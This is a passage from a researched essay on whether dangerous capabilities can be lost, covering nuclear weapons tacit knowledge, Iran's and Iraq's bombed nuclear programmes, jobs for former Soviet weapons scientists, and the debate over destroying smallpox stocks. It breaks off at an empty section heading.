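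### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Fourteen years before the audit, MacKenzie and Spinardi had argued that a loss of skill could one day affect nuclear weapons as a whole (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). They reasoned that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics and drawings. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without successors. Anyone who then wanted a weapon would still have the textbooks and diagrams but would have to reinvent the rest, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time.

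Some of the evidence comes from the wartime project at Los Alamos. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

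MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs, some a million lines long, could not replace judgement, which they had acquired from senior colleagues and from seeing how their designs performed in tests. No more than a few dozen Americans were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. Most designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a motive to stress judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to.

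The rest of the evidence comes from the spread of the bomb. The table gives approximate dates from MacKenzie.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
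| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

Each later country took longer than the Americans to reach a first test, despite knowing that a bomb was possible. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American bomb. They knew what the finished weapon should be like, but often not how to make its parts. In 1944 planners expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and its bomb differed from the one it had set out to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a detailed design from China and still took several years to master it.

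These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long building the weapon alone would have taken. Britain had less money than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to give up skilled staff. First tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie accepts as evidence against the argument. Three of the four later countries moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter mainly for the first step.

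MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense. People would still know that the weapons are possible, and knowing which approaches had worked would save later developers from trying the others. Nuclear power stations and makers of conventional arms would preserve some of the relevant skills. Later developers could also buy machines and software to do work the pioneers did by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as they thought South Africa had done to some extent.

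### Designing a weapon and making one

The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967, counts against part of this argument. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources, and it judged their design credible.

They had some help that a real newcomer would lack. They could describe an experiment to the laboratory, and experienced staff would work out a result. The staff also assessed the finished design. Even so, the ability to design a basic weapon seems unlikely to be lost when the last designers die, since good physicists could probably work it out again.

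But the physicists only had to produce a design on paper, not obtain materials, make parts or find out why a batch had failed. The Fogbank engineers already had a proven warhead design, yet for years they could not make one of its materials. A country that had let its whole weapons industry lapse could face many such problems at once, with no other factories or laboratories to help.

The Fogbank case may make rearming look harder than it would be. The NNSA wanted to reproduce one material because it could not test a warhead containing a different one. A country that only wanted a working weapon could choose whatever materials it was able to make. The NNSA itself expected to certify its substitute by the end of 2009, less than three years after restarting work on it. The loss of the original makers also did not prevent a recovery. The case fits the idea of uninvention less well than it fits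 Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive.

### Thirty years without testing

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that an accidental uninvention was plausible. Without tests, American designers would have to rely much more on computer simulation, and much of their judgement might be lost as they retired. Yet the laboratories have continued to maintain and certify warheads. In a 2012 study that Ritchie discusses, Benjamin Sims, a social scientist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke argued that this was because the laboratories had "repaired" a system in crisis. The government paid for new research facilities, and the laboratories reorganised their work around modelling and simulation. "Stockpile stewardship", looking after old warheads without testing them, gave the staff a new purpose and politicians a reason to keep funding the work.

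Sims and Henke's account is a good reply to the idea that knowledge of weapons must be lost once testing stops. A well-funded organisation can replace testing with another way of knowing whether a warhead works. But Sims and Henke also emphasise how much effort it took just to keep existing warheads as they were. Their account concerns laboratories that stayed open, so it offers little evidence about what would happen if a government closed them.

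Ritchie argues from the same effort that disarmament could last. If a rich nuclear power has to work this hard to keep its weapons complex going, a disarmed country would struggle to keep one in reserve. He distinguishes "weak" decline, in which a country has stopped making something but still has the materials, skills and institutions, from "strong" decline, in which these have begun to disappear too. Fogbank production was probably dormant, or in weak decline, in 1989, but by 2000 it had lost its plant and most of its people.

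His main example is nuclear testing. From 1993 a presidential directive required the United States to be able to resume underground tests within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and listed retirees they could call back. But a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". The Energy Department was more optimistic in 2017, planning on six to ten months for a simple test with some of the usual procedures waived. A test with full instruments would still take two to three years, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a test.

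New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that it makes little sense to demand irreversible disarmament, because disarmament can never be truly irreversible. Ritchie agrees that a country determined to rearm whatever the time and cost could probably do so, but he treats irreversibility as a direction to move in. The difficulty of relearning is also a problem for people who hope that disarmed countries could deter one another by being ready to rebuild. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning from the former American official Christopher Ford, who thinks weapons design can be terribly hard to relearn after a long absence.

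### Keeping knowledge at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted the spring issue of its national security magazine to preserving knowledge. The laboratory's classified library, the National Security Research Center, dates from 2019 and holds tens of millions of items. Its staff digitise the collection and record what experienced people know. A tool called Terrier lets researchers with the right clearance search more than two million documents by asking questions in ordinary language. It uses a language model but returns results from the documents instead of a general reply. The project's manager estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of documents by hand.

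Some of the most useful records come from Rocky Flats, a closed Colorado plant that made most of the country's plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Workers there documented each process in detail, and Los Alamos now uses their records in its work on pits. The makers of Fogbank left much less documentation. Even with better files, the engineers could not have learned from a search tool that the impurity mattered, because nobody had written that down. But the tool might have helped them find the original makers' notes on similar failures sooner.

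The laboratory relies on mentoring and practice to teach skills that documents do not convey, but it has let some practices lapse for long periods. In September 2025 its researchers used a proton beam to take a rapid series of images of plutonium in motion, which nobody had done at that facility since 2007. Anna Llobet, one of the lead scientists, had been working on the experiments since 2016. Some of those nine years were presumably spent designing new equipment and getting approval, rather than relearning old skills.

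## Nuclear programmes after bombing: Iran and Iraq

Iraq and Iran lost much of their nuclear programmes to enemies who wanted the loss to last, whereas the United States lost Fogbank through neglect. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and Iraq followed with a larger secret effort. Inspectors and sanctions ended that effort after the Gulf War of 1991, and Iraq never revived it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In early December 2026, nobody outside Iran could be sure whether it had begun to rebuild.

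### What the strikes destroyed in Iran, and what may remain

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Iran raised that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Iran had reached 60%, though it has always denied wanting a bomb.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined eight days later. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. A think tank estimated that the strikes destroyed 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Five months later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso examined satellite images of each site for *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They found that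 Natanz had no power supply, Fordow had lost its ventilation shafts, and the Isfahan plant that made uranium gas and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj were in ruins. They judged that Iran could neither enrich uranium nor make centrifuges in significant numbers.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the war that began on 28 February 2026 did little new damage to Iran's enrichment sites, and the attackers aimed instead at places suspected of weapons work. Israel also hit a uranium-processing facility in late March.

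The most valuable thing that may remain is Iran's enriched uranium. When inspectors last measured the stock, in June 2025, it included about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so this material would be enough for about ten. It has already had roughly 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

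Iran would not need many centrifuges to do the remaining 1%. By a rough calculation, about 170 of its advanced centrifuges, linked together and working normally, could finish one bomb's worth in about a month. Those 170 are less than 1% of the number the strikes knocked out. Albright and colleagues note that inspectors never established how many centrifuges Iran had built but not installed. In Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026), the former Israeli security official Avner Vilan says that some survived.

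The bombing badly damaged the workshops, but Iran has replaced workshops before. After an explosion at a Natanz assembly plant in 2020 and a drone attack on Karaj in 2021, it moved some of the work to Isfahan and repaired Karaj. This time it has lost more sites at once, and it needs imported equipment that sanctions forbid. Its technical skill has probably survived better than the buildings. Of the eleven senior scientists whom Israel listed as killed in June 2025, only two had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical.

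Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They still have not seen it. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels. It could be an empty hall or the place where Iran brings together its surviving uranium and centrifuges.

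### Whether the programme was "obliterated"

President Trump said in June 2025 that the three main sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". His director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in March 2026 that the enrichment programme had been "obliterated". She told senators that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, and that the entrances to the bombed underground plants were buried and closed with cement. Republic World's *Iran Has Been Militarily Destroyed* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in early December that the two campaigns would "guarantee" that Iran never had a nuclear weapon.

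IAEA head Rafael Grossi agrees that the strikes rolled the programme back considerably. But in CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026), he said that Iran still had the knowledge and industrial ability to enrich uranium. He was a little more cautious in November 2025, saying that rebuilding the industrial base would take time.

Iranian officials also say that the knowledge survived. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in July 2025 that bombs could not obliterate technology and science, and that Iran had the will to make progress again. But in November he acknowledged that Iran was not enriching uranium, because the plants had been attacked. The head of Iran's atomic agency, Mohammad Eslami, says in Xinhua's *Iran not to abandon nuclear technology on a "bullying" power's demand* (2026) that the country will keep what it has developed. Iran would have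 reason to say this whether or not it was true, since the claim discourages further attacks and reassures people at home.

| Who estimated | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Before June 2025 | Three to six months to a bomb |
| US intelligence | After June 2025 | Nine months to a year to a bomb |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms-control experts | After June 2025 | A bomb possible within a year |
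| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | After June 2025 | Set back "many years" |
| Grossi | After June 2025 | Some enrichment possible within a few months |

These estimates partly measure different things. Grossi was talking about restarting some centrifuges, not making a weapon. The estimates of time to a bomb start from a decision to build one, so Iran's having no known bomb 17 months later does not refute them. They also depend on how much goes right for Iran, a point CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* makes about the shorter ones.

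American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate by May 2026, after two months of the new war, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and the uranium was probably too deep for bombs to reach. "Obliterated" reasonably describes the Natanz enrichment halls, but not the programme as a whole, which may still have most of its uranium. There is little evidence for Hegseth's guarantee.

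### No repairs seen, and few inspections

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had not identified any activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) notes that this undercut Trump's case for the second war. Satellite images support Grossi on the main plants. At Natanz, for instance, a working plant would have needed its 19 large cooling units, but by early September 2025 Iran had scattered them around the site, apparently to protect them from another attack.

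But since February 2026 inspectors have visited only Bushehr, a power station the attacks left undamaged. At the other sites the agency relies largely on satellite images, which show roofs, roads and tunnel entrances but not activity underground. In February it reported activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it could not confirm. Iran also has good reason not to rebuild in places its enemies have already bombed. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the old plants are not running, but much weaker evidence that Iran is not rebuilding elsewhere.

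Other observers have seen construction. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a new roof on one Isfahan building and a path cleared into the destroyed one beside it. In September The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reported rebuilding at Taleghan 2, a site in the Parchin military complex that Israel had bombed at least twice. Iran is thought to have carried out bomb experiments there two decades ago. These reports need not contradict Grossi, who may have meant only the facilities Iran had declared to his agency.

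Iran is also building at sites that nobody has bombed. Work has continued at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, where Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) describes another site, at Behjatabad, which Iran began in December 2025 and has expanded unusually fast. The institute that studied images of Behjatabad said on 25 November that the site's purpose was unclear, and nothing links the uranium to it.

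The inspection dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued on Iran's behalf that safe access was impossible while attacks and threats continued. Western governments replied that inspectors faced no technical obstacle to returning. Grossi said on 18 November that he could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister, who suspected that the agency wanted to inspect the ruins to find out how well American weapons had worked. On 2 December Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement, while Iran refused to discuss the nuclear programme until the war ended.

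### Killing the scientists

Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts 19 dead, some of whom may not have been targets, and argues that the killings will have a lasting effect. Nine of the eleven on Israel's list had worked on the Amad Plan, the weapons programme that Iran wound down in 2003. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, and four in the device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Their average age was 60. The institute argues that probably only a few people in such a secret programme knew how all the parts were meant to work together.

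Israel had killed six scientists before, and Iran's programme continued without them. The institute thinks this time is different because Israel killed more people at once, threatened their potential replacements and offered rewards to informants. David Albright, who runs the institute, told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive in Tehran. It had stolen a large part of the archive in 2018, so the best-known surviving set of these records is in Israel.

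Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, argues against assassinating nuclear scientists. Killing them may slow the work, but it leaves in place the system that trained them and whatever they taught others. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's weapons effort, was killed in 2020, parliament ordered more enrichment and less monitoring. An assassination can therefore remove skill but increase the wish to use what is left. It is also morally and legally contentious, since the scientists held civilian posts and the attacks killed many of their relatives.

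The institute's own evidence partly supports this view. Ten of the eleven men had university posts, and two of them had helped plan how to preserve the programme. In meetings in 2003, its leaders divided the work into secret research and open research that they could explain as something else. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi insisted that the number of staff would not fall, and a colleague said they must record everything and not lose good people. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani later trained students in related subjects, partly so that the secret programme could recruit them. By the time Israel killed Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani in 2025, they had had more than twenty years to carry out the plan.

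Killing scientists has probably hurt the design and testing of a weapon much more than the enrichment of uranium. Jim Lamson, a researcher quoted by the radio station WHMI, says the full impact "remains unclear". The president of a university that lost five professors said only that filling the gap would take time. The effect on Iran's intentions may matter more. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, says the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons a necessity, though she is not certain that its leaders will build them.

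### Iraq after the Osirak strike

People who expect bombing to strengthen Iran's resolve often point to Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq bought from France. Israel bombed it on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating, because Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq turned to enriching uranium. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention, and Jafar later led the secret effort. He chose a method that the Americans had used in the Second World War, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. It was wasteful, but Iraqis could read about it in open American publications and make much of the equipment themselves. By a widely quoted estimate, the nuclear staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. By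 1991 Iraq still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb, though many experts thought it was only a few years away from doing so.

Scholars disagree about whether the strike on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the attack Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. In her view, the attack gave Saddam a reason to start one and to hide it, though she accepts that it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Dan Reiter, also a political scientist, had already argued that the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb, because inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it.

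Others think Saddam already wanted the bomb before the strike. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that in the 1970s and 1980s he hoped nuclear weapons would deter Israel from using its own, and so let Arab armies fight a long conventional war against it. On this view, the strike removed one route to the bomb and won Israel time.

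The two arguments are partly compatible. The records are good evidence that the strike did not create Iraq's wish for a bomb. Jafar's release and the move to enrichment three months later are good evidence that the strike changed how Iraq pursued one. Whether the strike explains the size of the later programme is much less clear, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran and did not begin serious work on a weapon design until about 1987. No one can show how much Iraq would have done if the reactor had remained under inspection.

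The raid also left the reactor's fuel intact. France had already delivered some highly enriched uranium, which stayed in Iraq under inspection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq rushed to turn this and some Soviet-supplied fuel into a single bomb, but war began before it could finish.

Iraq lost an imported reactor in 1981 and had to learn enrichment from almost nothing. Recovery is easier for Iran because it has already made thousands of centrifuges and has far more uranium. It is harder because Israel and the United States are watching Iran closely and have already bombed it again, whereas Iraq's enemies largely stopped watching and its new programme grew for nearly ten years without another attack.

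### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

American planners had only two nuclear targets on their list when they began bombing Iraq in January 1991. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), UN inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites, sixteen of them important. The bombing inconvenienced the programme but did not end it. Iraq's case is the main historical reason for caution about Iran, because an attacker can destroy every site it knows of and still miss most of a programme.

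The UN made disarmament a condition for lifting the sanctions it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its inspectors could go anywhere and have weapons equipment destroyed. Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s had similar powers, but the sanctions gave the UN inspectors more leverage. Iraq hid equipment and documents at first, and in June 1991 its guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment magnets. But the inspectors seized records and demolished the main weapons buildings, and by early 1994 they had removed all the highly enriched uranium. The sanctions kept Iraq from buying replacements, but they also caused great hardship for ordinary Iraqis.

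Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was buying aluminium tubes that might have been meant for centrifuges. The IAEA returned and reported in March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revival, but the United States and its allies invaded that month.

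The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, agreed with the IAEA. Its final report in 2004 concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily decayed since, and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Inspectors' lack of access between 1998 and 2002 had made Iraq seem more dangerous than it was. Poor access to Iran could make it seem either more or less dangerous than it is.

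The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to recover the ability to make weapons of mass destruction once sanctions ended. The evidence for this is weaker, because investigators found no written plan and relied on what Saddam and his officials told them, including remarks that subordinates had taken as hints. But his government had tried to keep the nuclear scientists it would need. It moved them to jobs in the military industry, stopped them from leaving the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s.

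Some documents and equipment also survived. In 1991 Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work, buried a barrel of documents and centrifuge parts in his garden. He dug it up for the Americans in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found one other scientist who had kept material related to uranium enrichment in the hope of resuming work. By 2003 Iraq still had drawings, sample parts, many of its experts and a leader who wanted a bomb, but it had no enriched uranium, no plants and no team with recent practice.

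The effects of inspection are hard to separate from those of sanctions. Inspectors destroyed the equipment, and sanctions limited the money and imports that might have replaced it. Sanctions also gave Saddam a reason to comply, and the Survey Group thought he cared more about ending them than about weapons. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food, and as income recovered, some research that employed former weapons scientists recovered too. Iraq might have regained its lost capability if sanctions had collapsed and inspectors had stayed away.

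### Jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists

Iraq kept its weapons scientists by refusing to let them leave. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists were left with little or no pay, and Western governments worried that other countries would hire them. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

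The United States responded with the Nunn–Lugar programme, which secured and dismantled Soviet weapons, and with related schemes that paid scientists for civilian work so that they would be less desperate to sell what they knew. The International Science and Technology Center, which Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Community agreed to set up in 1992, funded research by tens of thousands of people. Agahi suggests such schemes as one way to deal with expertise that survives a weapons programme.

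The best evidence that this worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference. This evidence is limited because the grants were not given at random, so recipients may have differed in other ways, and because scientists who said they would consider such a job might not have taken one.

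In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office audited a similar programme run by the Energy Department and was more critical. It found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the 97 projects it reviewed claimed no experience with weapons. Many were too young to have worked for the Soviet Union. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists and keep their facilities running, so a programme meant to stop weapons expertise from spreading was also helping weapons institutes preserve it.

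At least one Soviet weapons expert seems to have helped Iran. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for decades at a Soviet weapons laboratory, spent several years in Iran from the mid-1990s. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert, whom others identified as Danilenko, had probably helped Iran to develop a system for setting off explosives. Danilenko said he had worked only on making tiny industrial diamonds. No mass departure of Soviet nuclear scientists is known, but programmes to keep them there were not the only reason, since pay at home improved after the 1990s and many scientists did not want to emigrate.

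Kelsey Davenport, an American arms-control expert, warns that Iranian scientists may now be tempted to sell their skills, though she considers the risk of a nuclear black market low for now. Employing them would be harder than employing the Russians, because foreign sponsors would need to know who the scientists were and what they had worked on. Iran complains that it has no assurance that information it gives inspectors will not be used to plan attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran is unlikely to hand over a list of its surviving weapons scientists while Israel is killing them.

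## Smallpox after eradication

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977, and there have been no known cases since 1978. But laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep live virus, and its genetic sequence is public. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated, so the disease could spread more easily now than in the 1970s.

### What eradication removed and what it left

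Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected, and roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The virus had no animal host, so vaccinators could eradicate it by stopping all transmission between people. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* compares the cost of eradication to that of a dozen miles of highway. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, declared the disease eradicated.

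Laboratories still held frozen smallpox virus after the disease was eradicated. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories with stocks in 1975 and two in 1984, one in Moscow and the other at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other laboratories believed they had destroyed their samples or handed them over, but not all of them had. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

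In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found a box of old vials, some of which held freeze-dried smallpox virus from the 1950s (Asher, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, 2026). WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that six of sixteen suspect vials contained the virus, which was still viable in all six. One held a previously unrecorded strain. Staff later destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. Official counts can include only the stocks that laboratories know they have, and there may well be other forgotten samples.

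Undeclared stocks of smallpox virus may also exist. According to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), American intelligence agencies think Russia probably keeps some for military use. Outsiders cannot check this, but the Soviet Union did develop smallpox as a weapon.

### A death in Birmingham

The virus that caused the last known smallpox death came from a laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill in August 1978. She worked one floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. Doctors took almost two weeks to recognise the disease, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught smallpox and recovered. Health officials traced and isolated several hundred contacts, and nobody else fell ill. Bedson took his own life during the outbreak.

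An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. Experts disputed this at the university's trial for breaking safety law, and the court acquitted the university. Nobody has established how Parker caught the disease, though the virus almost certainly came from Bedson's laboratory. She had last been vaccinated in 1966, and her protection had presumably faded. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year because the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted fewer places to hold the virus. Parker's death persuaded other laboratories to give up their stocks sooner.

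A virus can return by accident, whereas Germany's army and Iraq's nuclear programme could return only if someone wanted them back and would fund their return. Virus stocks kept only for storage or study are therefore dangerous, even in the hands of people who would never use them as a weapon.

### Thirty years of postponement

In 1994, WHO's experts recommended destroying the two official stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly agreed in 1996 but has put off the date ever since.

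| Year | The Assembly's decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them "temporarily", with no new date |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that they should be destroyed, again with no date |
| 2024 | Keep them for research and review the matter by 2029 |

The 2002 resolution did the most to prolong the dispute, because WHO was to propose a new date for destroying the virus once research had advanced far enough for countries to reach a consensus. The two countries with the virus both wanted to keep it, so countries never reached one. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports that in 2011 the United States had the support of 27 countries, while Iran led the opposition with seven.

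The experts have also changed their advice. A review for WHO in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, according to Asher. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that live virus was unnecessary for developing safer vaccines but still necessary for new drugs, and they disagreed about diagnostic tests. By 2023 the committee considered access to live virus essential for the work it was recommending. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* now describes the advice to keep the virus as a consensus. (Variola is the scientific name for smallpox virus.)

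### Reasons to keep the virus and reasons to destroy it

The best argument for keeping live smallpox virus is that new drugs can be tested against it. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. Russia has since approved another, but it works in a similar way, so a virus resistant to one might resist both. Doctors have already seen resistance to tecovirimat in a few patients who took it for a long time against mpox, a related disease. A third drug, brincidofovir, has safety problems. The committee therefore wants drugs that work differently, and tests against the real virus are more convincing than tests against a relative. However, this argument could justify keeping the stocks forever, since a virus might become resistant to the next drug too.

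Weinstein (2011) argues in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?* that the virus alters the human immune response in ways scientists have only begun to understand, and that studying this might require intact virus. The physician Gareth Williams disagrees. In The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, he says that researchers can use genome sequences and make the important proteins separately, and that they have learned little from the stocks in thirty years. Williams's case is stronger for vaccines than for drugs, because manufacturers make the vaccines from a different virus, vaccinia.

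People who want to destroy the stocks also point to the danger of an accident. *Smallpox eradication*, by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, notes that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both sites. WHO replies that successive inspections have found the virus secure. The chance of an escape in any one year is probably very small, but it continues for as long as the stocks exist. Expert management does not rule one out, since an expert also ran the Birmingham laboratory from which the virus escaped.

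*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* makes the political arguments that other governments could use the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, and that without these official stocks, any new case would have to be deliberate. The second argument was already doubtful before the discovery in Maryland, which weakened it further by showing that a case could come from a forgotten vial.

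### What destruction would achieve now

When the World Health Assembly first set a date for destroying the known stocks of smallpox virus, doing so seemed a way to make its loss permanent, unless hidden samples existed. Scientists had already published complete genome sequences, but nobody could make a virus from a sequence that long. By 2016 the Assembly accepted that advances in synthetic biology had made this possible. Researchers have since re-created horsepox, a related virus, which led WHO's committee to treat the return of smallpox through synthesis as a real possibility.

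A published genome sequence is a very durable record of the virus, because copies are on computers all over the world and no government could recall them. But it provides only explicit knowledge, so making the virus from it would still take skilled people and equipment, whereas a frozen sample already contains the virus. WHO's rules forbid anyone to try to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and allow only the two official laboratories to hold more than a fifth of its genome. But WHO can only recommend that governments put these rules into law.

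Both sides of the debate over destroying the remaining smallpox stocks have used the possibility of rebuilding the virus to support their case. Those who would keep the stocks say that the world will need drugs and vaccines indefinitely, and so will need live virus to test them. Those who would destroy the stocks can answer that scientists could rebuild the virus if they ever needed it, so there is little reason to guard it in the meantime. Neither argument settles the matter. Destruction would still end the risk of accident or theft at two laboratories, but it would achieve less than it would have in 1980 because it would no longer make smallpox unrecoverable.

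### Inspections after the American withdrawal

The United States finished withdrawing from WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. The agreement over smallpox depends on WHO, which approves research on the virus and inspects both sites every two years. Tom Frieden, a former CDC head, had warned that the United States would need to be a member to inspect the Russian laboratory. Other health experts feared that countries would suspect the United States of planning to use its own virus as a weapon.

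Inspections of the American stock have continued so far. A WHO team visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May, three months after the withdrawal, and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO 2026). This is reassuring about the American site but doesn't answer Frieden's point about the Russian one, Vector. The latest Vector inspection listed in WHO's *Progress reports* to the 2025 Assembly was in September 2023. Inspectors visit only the declared collections, so they could not find a secret military one.

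### Defences that decline while the disease is absent

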